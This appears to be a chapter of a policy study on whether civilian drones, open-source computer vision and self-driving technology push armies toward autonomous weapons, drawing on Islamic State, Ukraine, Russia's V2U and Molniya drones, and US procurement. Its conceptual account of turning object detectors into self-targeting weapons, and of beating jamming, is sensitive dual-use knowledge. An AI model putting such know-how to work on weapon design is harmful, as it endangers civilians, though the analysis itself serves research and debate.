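The jihadist group Islamic State, which then held large parts of Iraq and Syria, first killed people with a drone in October 2016, when a bomb hidden inside one exploded as two Kurdish soldiers examined it. Within months its fighters were dropping small munitions from modified camera drones. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018), a study for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports that they carried out between 60 and more than 100 bombing attacks a month at the peak in spring 2017. General Raymond Thomas, who led US special operations forces, recalled a day when 70 drones were in the air and his side could respond only with small-arms fire.

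Islamic State got the aircraft, cameras, stabilised flight and radio links for its drones from the civilian market. It added munitions and simple modifications, which Rassler describes as easy to copy. It also centralised manufacturing and built a supply chain that reached at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. Investigators traced nine recovered drones to sellers outside the supply network Rassler studied, so the group probably had several networks.

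Without consumer drones, Islamic State would probably not have had this bombing fleet. It built some aircraft of its own but lacked the means to develop and mass-produce a stable one from scratch. Other armed groups have obtained mid-sized military drones from Iran, but that takes a state sponsor, as Eurasia Review's *Off The Shelf* points out, and Islamic State had none. It was a real example of the militia imagined earlier, which gets the weapon only if civilian industry has paid for the technology.

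The weapon the group got, however, was remotely piloted. Fighters steered the drones and picked the targets, and also used them to film propaganda and guide suicide drivers through the streets of Mosul. Rassler judges that the drones did not kill large numbers of people. Reported sightings fell to seven in September 2017 as the group lost territory. The campaign was too short to show whether a group with plenty of piloted drones goes on to want autonomous ones.

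### Ukraine and Russia

After fighting began in 2014, Ukrainian soldiers used DJI's Mavic camera drones for reconnaissance, mostly paying the $2,000 price themselves. Local firms saw the demand and began making their own reconnaissance drones before the full-scale invasion of 2022. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gave this account at an event the center published as *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025). She said Ukraine's heavy night bombers came from agriculture, where farmers had used the same kind of drone to spray fields.

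First-person-view (FPV) drones, the weapon that spread furthest, came from drone racing, in which pilots wear goggles that show what the drone's camera sees. In 2022 soldiers and volunteers in Ukraine adapted these drones to carry munitions, according to a 2025 report by the Kyiv School of Economics. The need was urgent because Russia was firing 40,000 to 60,000 artillery rounds a day and Ukraine only 5,000 to 7,000. During 2022 and 2023 most manufacturers bought their flight controllers, radios, navigation modules and cameras online from the hobby market. The war effort added the explosives, training and money, much of it from public donations. By 2025 drones accounted for 80–85% of strikes on frontline targets.

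Russia followed a similar path, though it entered the invasion with about 2,000 drones, most of them from a few large defence companies. Samuel Bendett, a specialist on Russian drones who spoke at the same CSIS event, estimated that Russia used up to 4 million in 2024. Volunteers and start-ups did much of the early work. The Molniya, a cheap attack drone, began with civilian engineers working at what CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* calls the "garage" level, and the state paid for mass production only after the drone had proved itself in combat.

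Bondar put Ukraine's output at about 800,000 drones in 2023 and 2 million in 2024, with up to 5 million planned for 2025. The Kyiv School of Economics put the capacity of Ukrainian factories, rather than their output, at 10 million a year for 2025. In July 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the country was producing 10 million a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). In late November, RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* reported an estimate of 8 to 9 million FPV drones for 2026.

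These numbers all count different things and come from people with reasons to sound confident. Purchases show the same trend, though. Ukraine's defence procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones by October 2026 as in the same period of 2025, according to *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026). The headline is misleading because its figure is for deliveries to one agency. Long-range drones make up a small part of the total. Ukraine was building about 300 a day in August 2026, or some 110,000 a year, according to *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (Militarnyi, 2026).

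### What the low price bought

The prices below are estimates from the CSIS event and the CSIS study of Russia. The machines differ in range and in the weight they carry.

| Drone | Origin | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone | Racing drones | $200–1,000 |
| DJI Mavic | Consumer camera drone | $2,000 |
| Molniya | Volunteer engineers in Russia | $300–5,000 |
| Lancet | Purpose-built munition from the Russian firm ZALA Aero | $50,000 |
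| Shahed | Iranian military design, now built in Russia | $20,000–70,000 |

The Molniya and the Lancet are the fairest comparison because CSIS considers their capabilities similar. In September 2025, observers reported about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 and about 400 of the Lancet. Even if every Molniya had cost $5,000, that month's launches would have cost $11 million, compared with $20 million for the Lancets. But a drone can be cheap without having a civilian design. Iran developed the Shahed as a weapon, and it costs far less than a missile of the same range, which Gregory Allen of CSIS put at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

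Some claims overstate how cheap drone strikes are. Ukraine's drone forces say that damaging one target costs $850 on average, a figure the Kyiv School of Economics repeats. But CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that without autonomous navigation a strike could take eight or nine drones, which would cost at least $1,600 at the lowest FPV price. Reusable bombers may lower the average. Even at several times $850 per target, drones are cheap compared with the weapons defenders fire at them. In the Red Sea, the US Navy shot down $2,000 drones with $2 million missiles, according to Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025).

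### Whose chips are in Russian drones

Foreign parts recovered from Russian weapons are another measure of the civilian contribution. Ukrainian military intelligence lists them in a public database, which held more than 5,350 components in January 2026. For its study of Russia, published that April, CSIS identified 705 drone parts in the database that could support onboard artificial intelligence (465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors). Most were commercial-grade electronics with both civilian and military uses. Companies headquartered in the United States made about 69% of the memory units, 57% of the processors and 38% of the sensors. Swiss companies made more than a fifth of the processors, and Chinese companies made less than 9% of all the parts.

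The Chinese share looks low partly because the count leaves out motors and batteries, which Russia buys from China for drones such as the V2U. The count also assigns each part to the country where its manufacturer has its headquarters, even if a seller in another country supplied it to Russia. CSIS names China as the main channel through which restricted chips reach Russia.

The count also does not show that 705 parts were running AI. CSIS says that the presence of these parts does not prove autonomy, and that it counted every processor theoretically capable of supporting autonomy. The sensors it describes as relevant include accelerometers and gyroscopes, which any drone needs to stay level.

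The larger difficulty for the slippery-slope argument is that most of these chips do not come from civilian autonomy. Companies make memory and general-purpose processors for every kind of electronic product, and would have made them without any work on delivery drones or driverless cars. Cheap computing is a common cause of civilian and weapon autonomy. Nvidia's Jetson modules are an exception. Nvidia sells these small computers largely for robots and other machines that interpret camera images, and Ukrainian specialists have found them in a V2U, a Shahed and a ZALA reconnaissance drone. In this case, a product for civilian autonomous machines went directly into weapons, including the V2U, which may choose its own targets.

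### Suppliers who objected

Neither DJI nor the Chinese government endorsed this trade. DJI suspended its business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022 and said it opposed the use of its products to cause harm. China began restricting exports of some drones and drone parts in 2023. If the political-power mechanism were at work, DJI, as the leading consumer drone company, should have been seeking military business, but it did the opposite.

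A supplier's wishes affect the cost-lowering mechanism only if they keep the product off the battlefield, and DJI's did not. When Allen mentioned in May 2025 that China claimed to have cut off both sides, Bendett answered, "No, not really." Russian soldiers were still raising money for Mavics and buying them in shops and online. Bendett called the drones irreplaceable because Russian substitutes were not good enough and home-made components could raise the price considerably. Islamic State had already shown that a determined buyer can use intermediaries in several countries.

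Chinese controls seem to have had more effect on parts. CSIS lists them among the pressures that shaped Ukraine's technology, and Ukrainian firms have been replacing Chinese circuit boards and cameras. One of them, Vyriy Drone, presented a batch of 1,000 drones made entirely from Ukrainian components in 2025. Ukraine was still some way from full independence from Chinese parts, since only 38% of its makers of drones, jammers and similar equipment used Ukrainian or Western components for more than half of their products. Production kept rising throughout, apparently because the controls leaked and Ukraine found substitutes.

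A report by the Kyiv School of Economics provides more serious counter-evidence. It found that the hobby market was no longer enough once Russia adapted. Jamming and other countermeasures created a need for radios, navigation and autonomy that were not sold commercially, and Ukrainian companies were developing their own in 2024 and 2025. In the terms of the earlier illustration, the military ended up paying for a good part of the technology itself. But the same report also found that specialised military equipment quickly lost its effectiveness or cost too much to make in quantity. Engineers got good results from ELRS, an open radio system used by hobbyists, because they could alter it themselves as Russian jamming changed.

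The civilian contribution therefore seems to have shrunk as the war went on, so it affected how soon the weapons came more than whether they came. Without the drone-racing hobby, Ukraine's capable engineers might eventually have designed a cheap attack drone, but they could hardly have had one in use within months of the invasion.

American experience suggests that the civilian market was not enough by itself to bring about mass drone warfare. The US armed forces could buy the same drones and download the same autopilots, and had far more money, but they did not field small expendable drones in large numbers. According to the Kyiv School of Economics, this was because their purchasing system favoured complex programmes that take many years. The Pentagon reclassified small drones as consumables only in July 2025, after watching Ukraine. Cheap civilian hardware led to mass drone warfare where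 armies were already fighting, but militaries elsewhere mostly did not adopt it.

### Do cheap drones make armies want autonomy?

In Operation Spider's Web, its attack on Russian airbases on 1 June 2025, Ukraine used drones with a hobby autopilot, but people chose which bases and aircraft to attack. Ukraine hid 117 drones in trucks, and Russian drivers who did not know about the cargo took them close to the bases. Operators then flew the drones remotely. The drones ran ArduPilot, which kept them on course when pilots briefly lost the signal, according to Chatham House. Ukraine says the drones damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft.

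Autonomy beyond flight lagged well behind the drones themselves. Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024, and in the same year its forces began buying 10,000 enhanced with AI, about 0.5% of that number. CSIS found that even with those, people still decided whether to attack. The Kyiv School of Economics says that armies could largely count on automatic take-off, landing and route-following by 2022, whereas drones that track a target and steer into it arrived during 2023–25. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, has a five-level plan that ends in full autonomy, and by 2025 it had completed the first level, terminal guidance. The cost-lowering mechanism predicts this order, because civilian industry had already paid to develop automatic flight. But the order could also arise simply because choosing a target is harder to automate, so it is weak evidence for the mechanism.

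Cheap drones could still have created a new demand for autonomy, most obviously because an enemy can jam their radio links. But replacing a cheap drone costs little. Suppose that guidance triples the chance of a hit, the low end of what CSIS reports for autonomous navigation. One guided drone would then score as many hits on average as three unguided ones, so adding guidance to a $500 drone would save money only if the module cost less than $1,000. On a $50,000 munition, the same improvement would be worth up to $100,000. If saving hardware were the only motive, makers of expensive munitions would have had more reason to add autonomy than makers of converted racing drones.

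An army with millions of drones and too few pilots has a reason to want autonomy that an army with a few hundred drones does not. Bendett said in 2025 that almost every drone over the battlefield had at least one operator, even in groups that the Russians call swarms. When the aircraft costs a few hundred dollars, the trained pilot becomes the scarce resource. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, where they once needed extensive flight hours.

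Large orders also make the software cheaper per drone. If a guidance program costs $10 million to develop (an invented figure), it adds $1,000 to the price of each drone when an army buys 10,000, but only $5 when it buys 2 million. Civilian industry made such large fleets possible, so it may have lowered the price of weapon autonomy even where it wrote none of the software. This is a better argument for momentum toward weapon autonomy than the presence of civilian parts in the drones, although it depends on governments choosing to buy that many.

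Jamming does not have to lead to autonomy, however, because other civilian technologies can keep a person in control. Bondar said that AI was hard, so Ukrainian developers tried something much simpler and connected the drone to its pilot by a fibre-optic cable. Nobody can jam the cable, and it carries a better picture than radio does. Russia was the first to use such drones on a large scale, against Ukrainian troops in its Kursk region in 2024. At sea, Ukraine controlled unmanned boats through Starlink, the commercial satellite internet service, which let operators strike Russian ships hundreds of kilometres away.

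The cable's weight reduces a drone's range and the load it can carry, which helps to explain why the Molniya uses basic terminal guidance instead. CSIS reports that this guidance is standard on all the versions in mass production. The operator picks a target, and the drone can finish the attack if the link fails. It follows movement and contrast in the image and cannot tell a tank from a tractor. The Molniya is launched about 2,200 times a month, so this limited autonomy is used on a large scale. That fits the earlier prediction that an army which already owns many piloted drones will prefer upgrading them to leaving them useless.

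Even without consumer drones, designers of purpose-built weapons would have had good reason to make them less dependent on outside signals. The 2020 war between Azerbaijan and Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh featured loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find something to hit. In Ukraine, Russian countermeasures made expensive satellite-guided weapons as well as cheap drones less effective during 2022 and 2023. But without consumer drones, designers would probably have been developing this autonomy for something like the 400 Lancets that Russia launched in a month, not for fleets of millions.

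## From public computer vision to target recognition

Consumer drones gave armies aircraft that could hold steady and follow a route, but a person still had to watch the picture and find the target. Software that can find targets came largely from computer vision, the field that gets machines to interpret images. Its researchers publish most of their methods, often with a program that anyone may download. Recognising a truck is much closer to deciding what to attack than flying level is, so military use of this software would support the slippery-slope argument better than military use of hobby motors does. Since 2025, Ukrainian investigators have recovered two types of Russian drone that seem to have picked their own targets. Both carried a small computer sold for robots, and one reportedly ran a public vision program.

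### From photographs to a target

An object detector is a program that draws boxes around the things it recognises in an image and gives each box a label, such as "truck", and a confidence score. The best-known family of detectors is YOLO, short for "you only look once", which researchers at the University of Washington introduced in 2015. YOLO processed an image in a single pass, rather than piece by piece as earlier detectors did, and could keep up with live video. Its inventors suggested using it in driverless cars.

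Four stages separate a program like this from a weapon. The first is general training. Developers show the software a very large number of photographs in which people have marked the objects, and adjust it until its boxes match theirs. YOLO's developers usually use COCO, a public collection of everyday pictures with 80 kinds of object marked, including people, cars, trucks and boats but not tanks. Much of what the software learns, such as how to separate an object from its background, also helps with objects that were never in the collection.

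In the second stage, retraining, a developer continues training the finished detector on a much smaller set of pictures of the objects that matter to the buyer. The software then has to run on a computer small enough to fly. Live video has at least 30 frames a second, each with millions of pixels, so developers shrink the program and look for a chip fast enough to keep up.

Finally, a tracker takes one of the detector's boxes and follows the object in it from frame to frame while another program steers towards it. CSIS watched a demonstration by The Fourth Law, the Ukrainian company with a five-level plan for autonomy. The pilot found a moving truck on the screen and flipped a switch. A red square appeared around the truck, and the software took over the flying.

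In that demonstration a person chose the truck. But once software has labelled everything in view, a simple rule about which label to prefer could make the choice instead. Going from recognising objects to selecting a target therefore takes little extra programming, but it turns terminal guidance into an autonomous weapon.

A weapon without a pilot watching needs a far better detector than one with a pilot. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drone searches an area with 10 military vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones. Its detector finds 95% of the military vehicles and mistakes 2% of the civilian ones for military. It will flag about 10 military vehicles and 20 civilian ones, so about two thirds of the flagged vehicles will be civilian. Reducing the error rate for civilian vehicles to 0.1% would cut the 20 to about one. That requires many pictures of the relevant military vehicles, taken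 in all seasons from the height at which the drone flies, and civilian developers have little reason to collect them.

### Who paid for each stage

Universities and technology companies paid for most of the general training, though the US Office of Naval Research helped fund YOLO. Armed forces had worked on automatic target recognition long before that. According to CSIS, machine learning improved performance and reduced costs that had put many such applications out of reach. This is a nearly pure case of the cost-lowering mechanism, because armies that already wanted the capability could now afford it.

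Ukraine had to organise retraining during the war. In 2022 no commercial product could analyse drone footage and classify Russian equipment. Volunteers who later became a defence ministry team called Avengers began by labelling video from fixed cameras along main roads and training models on it. When the Russian army retreated from northern Ukraine, its vehicles stopped driving past those cameras, and the models became much less useful. The team had to start again with drone footage, in which a tank might be a few pixels wide and seen from above.

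Avengers then wrote common rules for marking images and built what CSIS calls a "universal military data set". It also kept a separate set for testing, with tanks in other colours, under anti-drone nets or hidden in bushes, so that a model could not pass by memorising its training pictures. Small models trained on selected parts of the data did better than a single model meant to recognise everything. In Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones*, Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, explains that this is because reconnaissance drones look down from high up while attack drones fly low, so pictures from one may be unsuitable for training models for the other. The type of camera also makes a difference. Companies can train models on this data only on government computers, and they take away only the finished software.

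The civilian field therefore did not provide the images, labelling or testing that a careful army needs. A less careful army could skip some of this work. The Ukrainian company ZIR System trained its software on openly available data, and the software recognises infantry, artillery and tanks as well as private cars and minivans. The module locks on from a kilometre away and hits within about 90 centimetres of the target. These figures measure its aim but not how often the software mistakes a minivan for a military truck.

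The onboard computers came from civilian industry, but tracking has both civilian and military origins. The American company Skydio wrote its tracker in 2014 for consumer drones that filmed athletes, and later adapted it for military use. It has shipped about 1,000 drones to Ukraine, where soldiers use them to find targets for other weapons. But armies already had their own trackers. The Javelin anti-tank missile, in American service since the 1990s, follows the heat image of a vehicle that the gunner has picked. The basic Molniya's terminal guidance does not identify what it follows, so it needed no public object detector.

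### Borrowed models in Ukraine and Russia

Bondar told Breaking Defense in 2025 that most of the guidance software on Ukraine's AI-equipped drones derives from free, open-source models. These models let developers skip some of the slowest and most expensive work. CSIS adds that the saving matters most for drones that fly once, because the buyer cannot spread the cost of custom software over years of service. About a year before Bondar's study, such guidance still did not work well enough on small, cheap drones, and Russia had apparently introduced it on the expensive Lancet and then dropped it. The general models were free throughout that time, so they do not explain the timing of Ukraine's success, but battlefield data and a way to share it were new.

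In every system in that account, a person chose the target, and Bondar said that Ukraine was "very far from killer robots". Some of the companies nevertheless intended to go further. The Fourth Law sold its guidance module for roughly $50 to $100 and was testing software that would find targets without a pilot, on hardware that cost only slightly more.

CSIS found that Russia also borrows existing AI models instead of trying to compete with the leading laboratories. Its developers adapt open-weight models such as Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek, whose trained parameters anyone can download, for government and military applications. These are mainly language models, so the finding is weak evidence about target recognition.

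A CSIS comparison of two Russian drone companies concludes that one of them, ZALA Aero, probably uses the same software in its civilian drones and its Lancet attack drone. ZALA sells drones to civilian agencies and energy companies. Its IRRA software runs on board and picks out overheating equipment at energy sites, the edges of floods and hot spots in fires. A Lancet operator said in an interview that he could switch on a feature called "Ira" in the last part of an attack and that it "takes over and does the job". CSIS could not find that name in any military material, but found IRRA in descriptions of ZALA's civilian products.

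That conclusion depends on one operator's account and a similar name, but it is plausible because a program that spots unusual objects in thermal images would need little change to spot vehicles. Outside specialists were more doubtful about how much the Lancet does by itself. ZALA had advertised a strike on a fast Ukrainian sea drone, and Ukrainian technicians who studied the video told CSIS that the flight path looked like a human pilot's.

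Kronshtadt, the other company, depended on state contracts. It promised drone swarms and automated assistance for operators, and helped build a system that retrains recognition software on a military unit's own images. Yet when Ukrainian specialists took apart its Orion drones, they found no computer powerful enough for serious onboard AI. By August 2025, industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

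CSIS concludes from cases like these that AI works best in Russian companies that serve both civilian and military markets, because they collect more varied data, test in real conditions and correct their software sooner. If so, civilian work such as pipeline inspection would also improve weapons, which would be an important source of momentum toward weapon autonomy. But comparing ZALA with Kronshtadt cannot prove this. Kronshtadt builds large aircraft that are easy to shoot down, and it had debts and lost a major investor. ZALA is part of the Kalashnikov arms group and might have funded its recognition software without civilian customers.

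### The V2U

The V2U is the best-documented case of a drone that may choose its own targets. It is a small Russian aircraft with a warhead of up to three kilograms and a range of 40 to 60 kilometres. Ukrainian specialists and military intelligence examined V2Us that came down, and CSIS drew on their findings.

Drones that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems for the mobile phone network, so an operator could have been in contact with them. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of communication, so nobody could have steered them or approved an attack after launch, and there was no signal to jam. They still carried a camera, a laser to measure their height above the ground, and a Jetson Orin, a powerful computer from Nvidia's range for robots, fitted to a Chinese circuit board. The computer reportedly ran YOLOv5, a free public object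 detector.

The missing modem is physical evidence that is hard to explain if a person was meant to control the drone. It does not show what the software did, because a drone with no link could be flying to fixed coordinates, as cruise missiles have done for decades. The evidence that the V2U searches for targets comes from analysis of its software and its behaviour in the air. The account of the software is not entirely consistent. CSIS writes that the drone recognises things by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification", but YOLOv5 classifies objects into named categories.

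In the most striking incident, in May 2025, seven V2Us left their planned route after coming upon a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS treats this as a sign that the group selected its own target. But the V2Us recovered a month or two later still had modems, so a remote operator may have redirected the group. The claim that the drones coordinate by recognising the markings on one another's wings is also an inference from video, as CSIS acknowledges. CSIS says in its summary that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, and the evidence supports that degree of confidence.

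### Zaporizhzhia, May to July 2026

In 2026 a similar arrangement appeared on the Molniya, a much cheaper drone. Ukraine says Russia began testing self-targeting drones against the city of Zaporizhzhia in May. In late June, police and air-defence units shot down Molniyas with "artificial intelligence elements" near the city, according to sUAS News' *Ukraine's Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped "Molniya" Drones for the First Time* (2026). That phrase could refer to ordinary terminal guidance, which the Molniya already had.

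Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist and adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said on 1 July that a Molniya drone that hit an important site had no control antenna of any kind, only a camera and a computer (InternetUA, *"Це поганий знак": "Флеш" виявив нову модифікацію російського дрона "Молнія"*, 2026). He had seen the same arrangement in the V2U, and had warned earlier that Russia was using that drone to train its software. On 3 July, he said Russia was using the autonomous Molniya on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia (Костенко, *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*, 2026).

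On 6 July a group of about six drones attacked a petrol station in the city. One exploded and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation published in August. Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators had examined the wreckage of the drone that killed the three, and of other Molniyas that struck the city. None of the drones had an antenna to link it to an operator, and none of those in the 6 July attack was sending radio signals. The drones contained Jetson Orin modules, which cost a few hundred dollars.

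The module in the drone that killed the three was not encrypted, so the experts could read it. They found pictures of the terrain, which the drone could compare with its camera view to stay on course. They also said the code showed which kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack. They inferred that an operator sent the drone to a chosen place, such as a petrol station, where it looked for a specific object, such as a propane tank.

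Only the Ukrainian side has examined this code, and Ukraine has an interest in drawing attention to such weapons. The newspaper's reporters photographed Nvidia modules in the wreckage of two other drones, which confirms the hardware, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three does not appear in the article. Radio silence and a missing antenna rule out a pilot, as they do for the V2U, but the claim that the software selected a target depends on the code.

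A navigation failure may have caused the deaths. According to The Insider, the drone failed to get around a building near the petrol station and exploded beside it. If so, the software did not select the people who died, and the drone never reached the tank it was looking for. A careful buyer would pay to fix this kind of error, but Russia was using the drones over a city anyway.

Whether the drone was an autonomous weapon also depends on what counts as the target. If it was the petrol station, a person selected it and the software only chose where to hit it, but if it was the tank, the software selected it. The American directive is similarly unclear when an operator designates a formation of tanks. Treating the tank as the target seems better here, because no one could see what the drone had picked or call it off. Still, a Russian officer could honestly say that a human chose the target.

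Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia has caused with no human in the loop. They may not have been the first, because CSIS had written months earlier that Russia kept developing the V2U despite civilian casualties. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that Ukrainian forces are also testing systems that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to Meduza. No one has reported deaths from those attacks.

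### A computer sold for robots

The Jetson connects the two cases to civilian autonomy more firmly than anything else in the wreckage, because Nvidia designed it for machines that see and act. The company does not sell the module in Russia, where buyers get it through resale markets. A Ukrainian general, Vladyslav Klochkov, says a new version of the Shahed attack drone also uses one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. He made the claim while arguing that Ukraine buys new weapons too slowly, but Ukrainian specialists have separately found a Jetson in a Shahed. The German company Quantum Systems also puts Jetson Orins in the reconnaissance drones it sends to Ukraine.

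The module's price matters most on the Molniya, where it may double the cost of a basic drone, though the result is still far cheaper than a Lancet. Once developers had the software working on the V2U, they could apparently move it to a cheaper aircraft within about a year. Civilian industry had made this transfer from one weapon to another affordable, but nobody in civilian industry took part in it.

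Russian builders could probably manage without the Jetson. Ukrainian companies run recognition software on much cheaper boards, though perhaps with simpler models, and other manufacturers sell small computers for robots. Cutting off the supply of Jetsons might make a drone's vision worse or slower for a time without ending the programme.

### Papers, patents and one researcher's refusal

Two case studies cannot show how often vision research is used in ways its authors did not intend. Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues tried to measure something close to this in a study in Nature. They examined the purposes of more than 19,000 papers published at a leading computer-vision conference from 1990 to 2020, and of more than 23,000 patents that cite them.

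The number of papers that fed into surveillance patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s, according to Nature Asia's press summary, *コンピュータービジョンの研究が監視技術にどのように活用されているか* (2025). In a random sample of 100 papers and patents that the researchers read closely, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people, such as their faces, their movements, or the homes and streets they use. The United States and China produced far more of the papers behind surveillance patents than any other country. Many papers called people "objects", which made it harder to see what the work could do.

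These figures measure surveillance, not weapons. A company may never build an invention it patents. Data about people is a broad category, which includes the data a car uses to avoid hitting pedestrians. The conference also grew enormously over those decades, so some of the fivefold rise may reflect more papers. The study does show that detecting humans, which an anti-personnel weapon would need to do, has been a main focus of public vision research. It cannot show how many armies used the results, or whether they would otherwise have done the work themselves.

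Joseph Redmon, the lead inventor of YOLO, announced on Twitter in February 2020 that he had stopped doing computer-vision research because he could no longer ignore its military applications and the threat to privacy. In the 2018 paper on YOLO's third version, he had already asked what people would do with object detectors like it, and had joked darkly about military funding while disclosing that the Office of Naval Research paid for part of his own work.

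His decision had no visible effect on the supply of object detectors. Within months other developers released a fourth version of YOLO, and the company Ultralytics then published YOLOv5, the version that Ukrainian investigators reportedly found in the V2U. Redmon's earlier work also remained public. One researcher's refusal could hardly have done more, because thousands of people work on the same problem and the results are free to copy. His case therefore does not show that a refusal by the whole field would also have had no effect.

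### Necessary or convenient

Free vision software was probably close to necessary for the Ukrainian start-ups and the smaller Russian teams. None of them could have assembled millions of labelled images and developed a modern detector from scratch during a war. Large companies could have tried, but Kronshtadt's record suggests that a firm dependent on state contracts could spend years on the problem without fielding much. Without public computer vision, cheap drones that recognise vehicles would have come later, probably by years, and fewer groups could have built them.

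Large states, by contrast, had worked on automatic target recognition for decades and had their own laboratories, images and money. The US military also helped pay for research that it later drew on, for example in Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone footage. If universities had never developed modern detectors for photographs and cars, defence laboratories might well have reached something similar, at higher cost and with less competition to improve it. For these states the transfer was probably a convenience, although it could have saved them many years.

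Neither judgement explains why anyone removed the operator. Ultralytics released YOLOv5 in 2020, more than four years before the V2U reached the front, and the software was free both in July 2025, when the drones still had modems, and in October, when they did not. Removing the modems gave Russia a drone that Ukraine could not jam.

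## Self-driving vehicles and the barriers to military use

Armed forces have taken little from the driverless-car industry, and most of what they have taken helps with driving. If progress in civilian autonomy generally carried over into weapons, cars should be one of the clearest examples, because a self-driving car recognises people and vehicles and predicts where they will go next, which is much of what a target-finding weapon has to do.

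### Taxis and trucks in 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the leading American driverless taxi service. In September 2026 it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Its cars drive about 50 million autonomous miles a quarter (El Español, 2026, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*). It had roughly 4,000 cars in October and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). In California alone it completed 1.53 million rides in September, a record for the state, according to the regulator's data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

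Driverless trucks are some way behind driverless cars. Aurora, one of the main developers, had driven 440,000 miles by June 2026, a distance Waymo's cars cover in less than a day. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) describes the industry of the early 2020s as a "graveyard of failed startups". But a freight carrier has since agreed to buy 500 trucks that use Aurora's system. Aurora's manufacturing partner aims to be building trucks with the system at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (FleetOwner, 2026).

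On roads, then, the technology works and is growing fast, so its failure cannot explain why armies have taken so little of it.

### Vans for the base

The military's most direct borrowing from this industry is a contest called Robotic Operation for Autonomous Delivery and Sustainment (ROADS). The US Army launched it in May 2026 with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. DIU (2026) offers up to $30 million in prizes to companies that can bring "consumer-proven" driving technology to the Pentagon's more than 150,000 non-tactical vehicles, the ordinary cars, vans and trucks that move people and supplies around bases. Most stand idle for much of the day, often 22 to 23 hours, and the Pentagon hopes to manage with fewer.

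The rules in DIU's *Robotic Operation for Autonomous Delivery and Sustainment (ROADS)* stay close to what civilian companies already do. Entrants must start with a vehicle anyone can buy and show that within two years it could drive itself on public roads, with a remote operator to help in unusual cases. The vehicle must handle paved roads and well-kept gravel, but it does not need to drive off-road.

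Five teams have reached the testing stage: Applied Intuition, Perrone Robotics, Bot Auto, Forterra with May Mobility, and Overland AI with Gatik. Waymo is not among them. The test sites are Fort Benning in Georgia, where the first vehicles arrived on 4 November 2026, and Fort Hood in Texas. *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that people will drive the vehicles at Fort Benning for the first few weeks to map the routes. Those routes leave out the airfield, the ammunition supply points and the tactical compounds, which are the parts of the base most closely connected with fighting.

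Alex Miller, chief technology officer to the Army's chief of staff, did connect the contest with war. He said there was "a massive push to employ autonomy for warfighting" but that familiarisation and training start at home stations. Soldiers who get used to driverless vans might be readier to trust autonomous machines in the field, which would be the attitude-altering mechanism at work inside an army. But by Miller's account the push for military autonomy already exists, so the vans could only speed up a policy that started elsewhere.

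### Vehicles for the battlefield

The American armed forces also buy self-driving vehicles for combat units, though in small numbers. The table lists some recent awards, with ROADS for comparison.

| Date | Buyer and suppliers | Value | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Marine Corps; Oshkosh, with Forterra's software | $29.9 million | Self-driving ability for 48 missile-launching vehicles |
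| August 2025 | Army; Forterra, Overland AI and Scout AI | About $15.5 million | Prototype self-driving infantry vehicles |
| May 2026 | Army and DIU; ROADS entrants | Up to $30 million | Transport on bases |
| June 2026 | Marine Corps; Oshkosh, with Forterra's software | $92 million | The next version of the missile-launching vehicle |
| June 2026 | Marine Corps; Overland AI | Nearly $20 million | Uncrewed vehicles for air-defence units |

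The missile-launching vehicle is ROGUE-Fires, an uncrewed version of a light armoured truck that the Marine Corps built to carry anti-ship missiles. According to Shephard's *New ROGUE-Fires contract moves programme forward*, a marine can drive it by remote control or have it follow a vehicle in front. Forterra's software lets it drive itself off-road, as Marine Corps Times (2025) reported when the Marines ordered the first 48. Forterra (2026) announced the $92 million follow-on order on 1 June. The Army's prototypes, described in Defense Daily's *Forterra, Overland AI, Scout AI Nab Army Contracts For Autonomous Ground Vehicles*, use software that the three companies developed commercially.

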